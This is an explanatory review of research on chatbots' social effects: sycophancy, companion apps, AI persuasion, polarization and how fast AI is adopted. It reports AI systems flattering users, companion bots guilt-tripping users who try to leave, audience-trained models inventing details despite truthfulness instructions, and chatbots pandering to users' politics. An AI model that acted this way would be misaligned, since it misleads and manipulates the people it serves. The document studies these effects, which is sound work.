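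One set of 2,000 requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The set included only posts where the community had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases, so they matched the community's verdict about as often as a coin toss would. The human rate of siding with the poster was zero because of how the posts were selected, and Reddit users may be harsher than a sensible friend would be.

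Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how such answers affect people. In the most realistic, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half used a chatbot made about as sycophantic as commercial models, and half used one that wasn't sycophantic. Afterwards, the people who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right than the others, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point, or 10 percent.

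The effects were larger when people only imagined being in a conflict. Neither a machine-like tone nor the belief that a human had written the answer made a significant difference, so labelling answers as AI-generated is unlikely to help. In the 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues looked for a reason and found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

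Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot despite its effects on them. They rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This is the strongest evidence that approval and benefit can differ, because both were measured in the same people. Training a model on their ratings would have made it more sycophantic.

The word "dependence" in the title overstates what the data show. The experiments measured whether people intended to come back after a single conversation, not whether they relied on a chatbot for months. They also measured willingness to apologize, but not whether anyone apologized. Because they compared two chatbots, they can't show whether people would have done better talking to a friend, who might well have taken their side too.

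The 11 models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-4o. Companies have released several generations of models since, so the rates of endorsement may no longer hold. The experimental results are more likely to still hold, because they measure how people respond to flattery, whichever model produces it.

### Models that compete for an audience

Chatbot users rate answers to their own questions, but companies can also train a model on how well an audience receives its writing, which is even closer to what a social media feed does. El and Zou (2025) tried this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote product sales pitches, election campaign statements, and social media posts about news stories.

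El and Zou had a language model write two versions of a text about each product, candidate or story. Another language model then played 20 different people, who each picked a favourite. El and Zou trained the first model on the version that most of these simulated people chose. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people would say about each version.

The trained models won more often and also misled more often. Harmful content rose in 18 of 20 measurements, which covered two models, two kinds of training and five types of harmful content. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone when the product description didn't include that detail. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the source article gave a figure of at least 78. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

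El and Zou's headline figures need care, because most of the harmful content was rare to begin with:

| Setting and model | Harmful content | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | +12% |
| Social media, Qwen | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

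The figures are for the variant that also predicted the audience's comments. The 14 percent rise in misrepresentation means about three more misleading pitches per thousand. In the setting most like a social network, one of the two models became more truthful.

The audience was simulated too, but El and Zou checked one result with people. Human judges preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent), so the persuasiveness carried over to people, at least in sales. The study adds to the comparison a way engagement could shape content before any ranking takes place. A feed can only promote an exaggerated post after somebody writes it, but a model that learns from the same reactions can write one on request.

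### Companions and heavy use

Of all AI products, companion chatbots have the business most like a social media platform's. People use them for friendship, romance or emotional support rather than to get a task done, so a company has few ways to judge success except by whether users stay and come back.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. About four in ten replies tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty. In experiments, such replies kept people talking, more out of curiosity and anger than enjoyment. Something similar happens on X, where people reply to posts that clash with their values. One of the apps, designed for wellbeing, sent no such replies, so the behaviour is a choice rather than a property of the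 technology.

The effects of heavy use are less clear. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. By the end, those who used it most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers assigned only the type of conversation and whether it was by text or voice. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so lonely people may have used it more. Studies of teenagers and Instagram have the same weakness.

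Some people also use general-purpose chatbots as companions. In a survey cited by Cheng and colleagues, nearly a third of American teenagers said they had had serious conversations with an AI instead of a person. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. When it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users who had grown attached to the old one protested, and OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers within days. Rules that let users move their data between services would not weaken this kind of attachment.

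### Money, audiences and rules

Chatbot companies earn most of their money from subscriptions and business customers, which weakens the comparison with platforms. A subscriber to an ad-free plan pays the same for ten messages a month as for a thousand, and the thousand cost the company more to answer. OpenAI said when it introduced ads that free users could turn them off by accepting fewer messages a day, whereas Facebook would not have wanted its users to read fewer posts.

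A subscription still gives a company a reason to please users, even if it doesn't care how many hours they spend with its chatbot. People renew subscriptions they enjoy, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted to return to the chatbot that flattered them. Business customers are a better safeguard because an employer who pays for software or legal research will eventually find out whether the answers were right, whereas nobody checks advice about a quarrel with a sister that way.

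Chatbots have no public audience, which further weakens the comparison, particularly for polarization. No third party gains followers from what a chatbot says in private. If feeds did much of their damage by rewarding politicians for insults, chatbots cannot do the same, except when people use them to write posts.

Privacy also makes any harm harder to detect. Outsiders could at least collect public posts on social media, whereas only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. Belli therefore expects auditors to depend on people who donate their chats, but anyone can also send a chatbot thousands of test questions, as Cheng and colleagues did without a company's internal data. Such tests miss long conversations with a user the chatbot remembers. OpenAI, the only party in a position to check, has found that memory can make the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it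 has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

Chatbot companies have also published rules for how their products should behave, in more detail than platforms ever did for their feeds. OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time of the GPT-4o update but didn't prevent the model from becoming sycophantic. They still gave users and staff an agreed standard to cite in complaints, and OpenAI conceded that such goals need to be backed by tests.

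It is harder to hold OpenAI to its advertising principles. The company says that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but in 2025 it listed usage patterns among the things it reviews when testing a new model, and outsiders can't tell when reviewing those patterns becomes optimizing for them. In March 2026 it reported that ads had had no effect on its measures of consumer trust (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*). Trust is a poor test of whether a chatbot serves its users, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments put more trust in the chatbot that misled them about themselves.

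## Whether chatbots push opinions apart or together

To polarize a country, chatbots would have to push many people's political opinions in different directions. They might do this by arguing for a position, by agreeing with whatever each user already believes, or by supplying posts for social media feeds. Some writers instead expect chatbots to bring people's opinions closer together, around what experts believe.

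### How well chatbots persuade

In text conversations, AI models now change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Conversations in the first study lasted a median of 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved people, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved them.

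| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics. In coaching sessions, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but their results did not improve significantly.

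The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

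Most of the persuasive effect fades with time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

These experiments also pay people to sit through an argument, which nobody has to do at home. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

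- One group used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The last used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot could bring up the policy only when a related subject arose, which may happen rarely when people use a chatbot for recipes and emails. The experiment covered only one policy, but it is the best evidence so far that persuasive AI has a smaller effect in daily life than in survey experiments.

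Political campaigns could try to arrange the open kind of conversation. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes American campaigns experimenting with AI text messages before the midterm elections, sometimes to persuade. Chen, Kalla and Le found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). Yet Tadepalli sees no evidence of such persuasive power outside experiments, even though any campaign could use it (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026). This is only weak reassurance, because outsiders rarely see private conversations.

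### Why persuasion need not polarize

Persuasion can divide people or bring them together, depending on which way it pushes them. Suppose one group rates a policy 30 out of 100, another rates it 70, and a chatbot can move anyone by 10 points. The 40-point gap grows to 60 if the chatbot pushes the groups apart and shrinks to 20 if it pushes them toward each other.

| What the chatbot argues | First group | Second group | Gap |
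|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| For the policy, to everyone | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Against each person's view | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| For each person's view | 20 | 80 | 60 |

The chatbot is equally persuasive in the last three rows, but it widens the gap only when it argues for what each person already thinks. Hackenburg and colleagues mostly tested the second row, where everyone hears arguments for the same position. Even one-sided persuasion can narrow the gap, because people who oppose the position have more room to move toward it. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI.

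Results from experiments around recent elections were closer to the third row. PsyPost reports that in the American trials, a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100. The effect was particularly large among the candidate's opponents, such as Trump supporters asked to consider Kamala Harris.

Chatbots may also be better at weakening opinions than at strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a study in which researchers told an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on housing, immigration and the economy. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the AI could strengthen those views. If this holds generally, the outcome in the last row of the table is much harder to achieve than the others.

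People can move closer on policy without liking their opponents more. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive AI messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how they regarded the other side. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, however, describes an experiment in which people felt less animosity towards the other side if they believed that an opposing message came from an AI. The message may have seemed less like an attack because they didn't think an opponent had written it.

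Campaigns have little reason to reduce animosity, though. If they aimed chatbots mainly at their own supporters, as presidential campaigns did with most of their Facebook and Instagram ads in 2020, they would be trying to produce the outcome in the last row of the table.

### When chatbots agree with the user

A sycophantic chatbot supports each user's existing views even if no campaign has set it up to do so. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with chatbots that agreed with people made their views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed made them less extreme and less certain. People preferred the chatbots that agreed with them and considered them unbiased.

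That conflicts with the study in which AI didn't strengthen anyone's views. This may be because being told you are right has a different effect from hearing someone argue for your position, since an argument can reveal weaknesses that praise conceals. Researchers haven't tested this directly. They also define sycophancy differently, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out. Some use the term for agreement with false claims, others for support of a user's politics. If an experiment compares an agreeable chatbot only with one that argues back, nobody can tell which of the two changed people.

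A chatbot can make people overconfident through the examples it picks, even if it never flatters them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Suppose the rule is "even numbers" and someone guesses "multiples of four". If the chatbot offers 8, 12 and 16, the guess seems to be confirmed, whereas random even numbers would soon include one such as 6, which shows that the guess is wrong. An ordinary GPT chatbot behaved much like one told to confirm people's guesses, and its users' confidence rose by 0.24 standard deviations. The task had nothing to do with politics, but someone who asks for evidence that immigration raises crime could likewise get examples that fit the belief without testing it.

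Chatbots adapt to a user's politics, at least with simulated users. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports an audit in which language models played people with various political views and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot built into X. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations, and they agreed most with the simulated users who had the most extreme views. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts, depending on the user.

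#### When tailored answers split a population

Michaud and Jansson (2026), in *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model*, work out mathematically when such tailoring would drive two groups apart. Opinions run from −1 to 1. In one version of the model, both groups hear the same mixture of everyone's opinions, but an intermediary such as a chatbot adjusts the message to suit each group:

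message = tanh(β × [(1 − τ) × average opinion + τ × the group's own opinion])

Here τ (tau) is the share of the message that reflects what the group already thinks, and β (beta) is how strongly the intermediary amplifies it. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. Each group's opinion then drifts towards the message it receives.

Small differences between the groups grow if τ × β is greater than 1. With β at 2 and τ at 0.4, the product is 0.8 and the groups come together. If τ rises to 0.8, the product is 1.6, and groups that start on opposite sides of the centre, equally far from it, end up at about −0.89 and 0.89, even though nobody is in an echo chamber.

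Since τ can't exceed 1, the groups separate only if β exceeds 1. In this model, a chatbot can polarize people if it exaggerates their opinions, but not if it only repeats them. The model contains no data, so it can't show whether today's chatbots exaggerate opinions or only repeat them. Rathje and colleagues' results suggest that real people may become more extreme even when a chatbot only agrees with them.

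#### Choosing a chatbot by its politics

People could also sort themselves politically by choosing different chatbots, as they do with television channels. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, a Financial Times analysis used YouGov polling data on which AI services Democrats and Republicans prefer. But a preference for a service doesn't show that people chose it for its politics, since they may use it because it came with their phone or because their employer pays for it. Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them, so political sorting is plausible, but its effect on polarization is unknown.

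### AI content in social feeds

People who never talk to a chatbot can still read what one wrote. Campaigns spent at least $137 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms, according to a New York Times report cited in Kotran's *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (2026). Kotran also quotes researchers at Harvard's Ash Center, who by late October had found no prominent case of a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) misleading a particular group of voters.

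*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. AI makes political content easy to produce, but most people still consume little political news, and lasting changes in public opinion are still hard to achieve.

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) warns of large groups of coordinated AI accounts that pose as ordinary people. Even if these accounts persuade no one directly, real users who see many of them express the same opinion may think that most people hold it. The engagement-based feed on Bluesky similarly misled people about their own network. But no experiment covered here has measured what these fake accounts do to affective polarization.

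Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested AI tools that help people write on social media. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, they put 680 Americans into groups of five on an imitation social platform, where they discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools: a chat assistant, conversation starters, feedback on drafts or suggested replies.

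All four tools made comments longer, with the chat assistant, for example, raising the average from 19 words to 29. But all four led to more "dislike" reactions, and none improved people's opinion of the discussion. In the discussion of basic income, people who used suggested replies chose one that agreed with the previous comment about half the time, so the tool didn't turn the discussion into an argument. The experiment mainly measured participation and quality, so it provides little evidence about polarization.

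In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) measured polarization as the spread of opinions in networks of 25 positions. At each position, a person or a copy of Grok read statements from neighbouring positions about whether red meat causes disease, chose the one the group would most likely accept, and rewrote it. After eight rounds, the spread was 0.45 in the all-human network and 0.20 in the half-human, half-AI network.

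The difference between these two networks, which seems encouraging for AI, could be chance, because the researchers ran each one only once. Even after 21 runs of the all-Grok network, the uncertainty around its average spread of 0.36 ranged from 0.22 to 0.49. The instructions also mattered, as the average spread rose to 0.57 when the researchers told the copies of Grok to give their own opinions instead of seeking agreement. The researchers also deliberately avoided a divisive political question.

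### The case that chatbots bring people together

Dan Williams thinks social media weakened the influence of experts. In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (2026), he argues that chatbots will do the opposite. He calls them "a technocratising force" because they shift influence back to expert opinion (quoted in Roper, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, 2026).

The argument concerns how the technology works as well as its content. A feed rewards whoever attracts attention, whereas a chatbot draws on a huge store of knowledge to answer a particular person's question, and its makers try to keep the answers accurate. According to Hvylya, Williams also thinks chatbots have advantages over human experts because they engage patiently with doubts and don't make people feel looked down on. The writer Dylan Matthews similarly calls AI an "epistemically converging" technology, which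 brings people's sense of reality closer together.

Kotran adds that AI companies build their models for business customers first, so ordinary users also get the accuracy those customers pay for. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 42 percent of American adults said they used chatbots to search for information.

#### Changing minds about conspiracies

The best-known evidence for this view is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence point by point. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. The result was striking because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that facts therefore couldn't change them.

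Later experiments confirmed that AI can reduce belief in conspiracies, but showed that it can also increase it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model they talked to had been told to argue either for or against the theory. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth.

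Accurate arguments had some advantages over false ones. Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced very large changes in belief more often than arguing for it, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments. People who had heard a theory refuted also wrote better mock social media posts about it, while those who had heard it promoted wrote much the same posts as before. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. So chatbots move people towards shared facts when their makers build them to, not merely because facts are more convincing.

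#### Helping groups agree

Chatbots can also mediate between people who disagree. Tessler and colleagues (2024) built a system called the Habermas Machine and tested it in Britain in a project with 5,734 participants. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question, and the AI drafted a statement that all of them might support. They criticized the draft, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Gaubert and colleagues note that the system also preserved minority views.

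The UnPopulist's panel *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* discussed similar attempts to build consensus in Taiwan and elsewhere. But Janet Connor of Leiden University warns of "illusions of consensus" on Polis, a platform that identifies statements popular across opposing groups and has experimented with language models. Connor objects that people used to reach consensus by talking to one another, whereas Polis treats it as a pattern for a computer to find. The objection applies less to the Habermas Machine, since its participants could reject and amend the statement. But because they did so through a machine, they may have learned little about how to disagree with each other.

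#### The Financial Times test

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the journalist John Burn-Murdoch (2026) tried to measure how popular chatbots affect users' opinions. He took 61 topics from a large American election survey and had language models, playing users, discuss each one with the chatbots. Half of the simulated users had political views taken from real respondents. The chatbots differed in their politics, with Grok to the right of the others, but all of them moved the simulated users away from the most extreme positions, even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics.

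Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion by giving 80 percent weight to their original position and 20 percent to the chatbot's answer. James Rosen-Birch (2026), writing in UnHerd, objects that the users weren't real and that nobody observed anyone changing their mind.

In an invented example that shows why this matters, one hardliner is at 0 and another is at 10 on an opinion scale from 0 to 10.

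| Chatbot's answers to the two users | Their opinions afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 (the same for both) | 1 and 9 | 8 |
| 3 and 7 (partly adapted to each) | 0.6 and 9.4 | 8.8 |
| 0 and 10 (full agreement) | 0 and 10 | 10 |

Under this formula, agreement can never make anyone more extreme, but Rathje and colleagues found that it does. Burn-Murdoch's test is therefore evidence about what chatbots say, not about how they affect their users. It also shows how chatbots could pander and still be more moderate than their most extreme users, as in the second row.

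The 20 percent weight is probably too high for ordinary use. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models changed people's opinions when researchers told the models to argue for a side. In normal informational conversations, the models' own leanings had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out any effect large enough for them to consider important. This weakens both the fear that politically biased chatbots will sway their users and the hope that moderate answers will make readers more moderate.

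### Competition and owners

If chatbots do bring people together, competition for users could weaken the effect. In Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiments, participants who talked to a model promoting a conspiracy rated it as more informative and collaborative than other participants rated a model refuting it, and they trusted AI more afterward. Together with users' preference for agreeable chatbots, this suggests that a company could gain users by telling them what they want to hear. Business customers give companies a reason to favor accuracy, but a company could sell accurate tools to law firms and a more flattering companion to everyone else.

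A chatbot's owner might also want it to have a political slant. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds the most persuasive models can decide which positions those models argue for. The eight-week experiment suggests that a hidden slant on one policy would have little effect in the short term. Nobody knows whether the effects of a slant across hundreds of subjects would accumulate over several years.

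The effect of a slant on polarization would also depend on who used the chatbot. If one company dominated the market, its slant could push everyone the same way and leave the country no more divided. If left-wing and right-wing users each had their own chatbot, much smaller slants could drive them apart. A competitive market protects people from a single owner's politics but makes this kind of division easier.

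Williams hopes for convergence, but accepts that experts are often biased and wrong, and that chatbots might reduce the diversity of opinion. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, similarly warns of a new kind of groupthink. Every measure used here would show a population as depolarized even if its members agreed on something false.

None of these studies followed people through years of using chatbots. The longest period of regular use was eight weeks, in Velez and colleagues' experiment. The ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues measured the remaining effects of earlier conversations. Few of the studies measured affective polarization. None gave chatbots to some whole communities and not to others, so their results would miss an effect that spreads through politicians or journalists. Researchers could still run such an experiment in the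 United States, where about half of adults had never used a chatbot by spring 2026, according to Pew figures cited by Kotran. Researchers began their large experiments on Facebook only after most of the country had joined.

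## How fast AI has spread, and how fast institutions have answered

Pew found that about half of Americans have used a chatbot, which is lower than some other estimates of AI use. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts the share using generative AI in May 2026 at 62 percent. Neither figure measures how much people used the tools.

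People who say that AI is moving faster than social media did may be talking about how fast the models improve, how fast people try them, how fast people come to rely on them heavily, or how fast they change society, and these speeds differ a great deal.

### The models

In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026). The group attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Seven months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the skills models need for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

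Facebook changed its features often in its first years, but nobody could have plotted the site's general ability on a chart, as people can with AI.

### The users

ChatGPT reached 100 million users far sooner than the big platforms did, but its lead after that was much smaller. The table shows monthly users.

| Service | Time to 100 million | Time to 1 billion | From 100 million to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
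| Facebook (launched February 2004) | 4.6 years | 8.6 years | 4.0 years |
| Instagram (October 2010) | 2.4 years | 7.7 years | 5.3 years |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | 2 months | 3.5 years | 3.3 years |

The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that a billion people used the ChatGPT app in May 2026, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*. The estimate leaves out people who used only the website, so ChatGPT may have reached a billion users earlier. OpenAI announced a billion active users across all its products that summer. CTV News compared this with the six years Facebook took to reach a billion, a figure that is right only if the count starts in 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public.

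Facebook also had fewer potential users. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that about 1.6 billion people were online in 2008, compared with about 6 billion in 2025. Given that difference, Facebook's growth from 100 million to a billion users was more impressive.

Vykhrest, formerly of TikTok, cites the two-month figure as evidence that AI is compressing decades of adoption into months. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call the chart behind this figure misleading. Facebook and Instagram were bound to start slowly, because they needed people's friends to join and a chatbot doesn't. The chart also stops after two months, when most users were curious people responding to publicity. Meta's Threads grew as fast at first and then disappointed.

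Narayanan and Kapoor added that ChatGPT had apparently needed another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. That was a fair point about 2023, but growth then picked up. The statistics site DemandSage lists 200 million weekly users in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million that October. By October 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion. OpenAI had reached its first billion seven months later than it hoped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). One reason was competition from Google's Gemini, which had 950 million monthly users by July, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*.

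### How much people use it

Nearly 90 percent of Americans who use generative AI use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Since 62 percent of the population uses it, about 16 percent use it daily. Daily use was more common on Facebook, which reported 483 million daily users out of 845 million monthly ones, or 57 percent, when it filed to sell shares in 2012. Facebook was almost eight years old by then, twice ChatGPT's present age.

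Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, and 16 percent used it daily. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

Surveys of how many people have recently used AI can give a very different impression from surveys of how much time they spend using it. In 2024, economists reported that about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI. According to Fortune (2024), Narayanan objected that this would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for one limerick in the past month. The same economists estimated that AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. That estimate is two years old, and the share has probably risen since.

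Only a net 4 percent of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years, according to Stanford's summary of surveys of senior executives in seven countries. Paying for a product is also a sign of commitment, and when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, a little over 5 percent of them subscribed, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*.

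### The effects on society

The machine learning researcher Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life". After a few weeks in New England, Lambert thought it would have been easy not to think about AI at all there. This is anecdotal, but it fits the figures on daily use.

Some effects have arrived anyway, such as companion chatbots and the harm done by sycophancy, which Narayanan and Kapoor say surprised most observers. The widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened when they wrote. They found the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions of what AI would be able to do by 2026 eerily accurate, but not most of his predictions about society.

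ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, and few effects of AI are visible yet. The history of social media suggests that this is little reason to relax. At the same age, in February 2008, Facebook had fewer than 100 million users and had not begun to rank its feed by engagement. If a later study of American colleges is right, Facebook had already worsened students' mental health by then, though nobody showed it until 2022.

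### The case that people set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, through the same slow steps as earlier technologies. They consider a "normal" technology capable of being important, since they also apply the term to electricity and the internet.

They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan for the World Bank, illustrates this with programming. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. Individuals then build simple apps with the editor, and much later software might be personalized for each user. Each stage has its own speed limit, so speeding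 up the first does not speed up the last by the same amount.

History partly supports the view that AI will spread slowly. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 percent of American households and the telephone about six, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, though later technologies have tended to spread faster. Organizations can be slower than households. Air traffic control still runs on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

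If this is right, institutions have time to respond. Harm happens when people use AI, not when a laboratory trains it, so employers, regulators and users have many chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can predict the harms, so they favour resilience, meaning the ability to notice damage and recover from it quickly.

Their 2025 guide also explains why AI *feels* faster. People who got the internet in the 1990s first had to buy a computer, and by the time they could afford one, they had often practised at work or at a friend's house. A new chatbot feature reaches everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use it, even if they usually decide not to. Narayanan and Kapoor say they first dismissed this feeling as a bias but later concluded it had a real cause.

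They have kept to the main claim as the models have improved. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan argued that the framework holds unless something breaks the continuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Even then, Narayanan said, no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but people and organizations to still set the pace of social change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years.

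The evidence on political persuasion both challenges and supports this view. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. A year later AI models out-argued elite debaters. The debates were about government policy, so they don't strictly refute the prediction, but they make it look doubtful. But eight weeks of covert persuasion in ordinary use hardly moved anyone, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this lag between AI's abilities and their effects.

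### The case that AI won't wait

Those who expect faster change make two arguments. The first is that AI runs on phones people already own and inside apps they already use, so it doesn't need the new wires and machines in the home that slowed the spread of electricity and the telephone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but reply that getting access was only one of many steps in adoption, and that removing this one has probably made adoption slightly faster.

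An example in their own guide suggests it can matter more than that. For almost a year after OpenAI released reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Then the company changed the default so that GPT-5 chose the model automatically, and use rose dramatically even though users hadn't learned anything new. Facebook's users likewise got engagement-based ranking without choosing it.

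The second argument is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. It examined internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI and saw no obvious obstacle to further speed-up over the next year.

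At double speed, a year's progress takes six months. But METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the team analysed the tests, so the same progress might take between four and eleven months. With other companies' models included, the estimate is 1.4 times, or between eight and nine months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in spring 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

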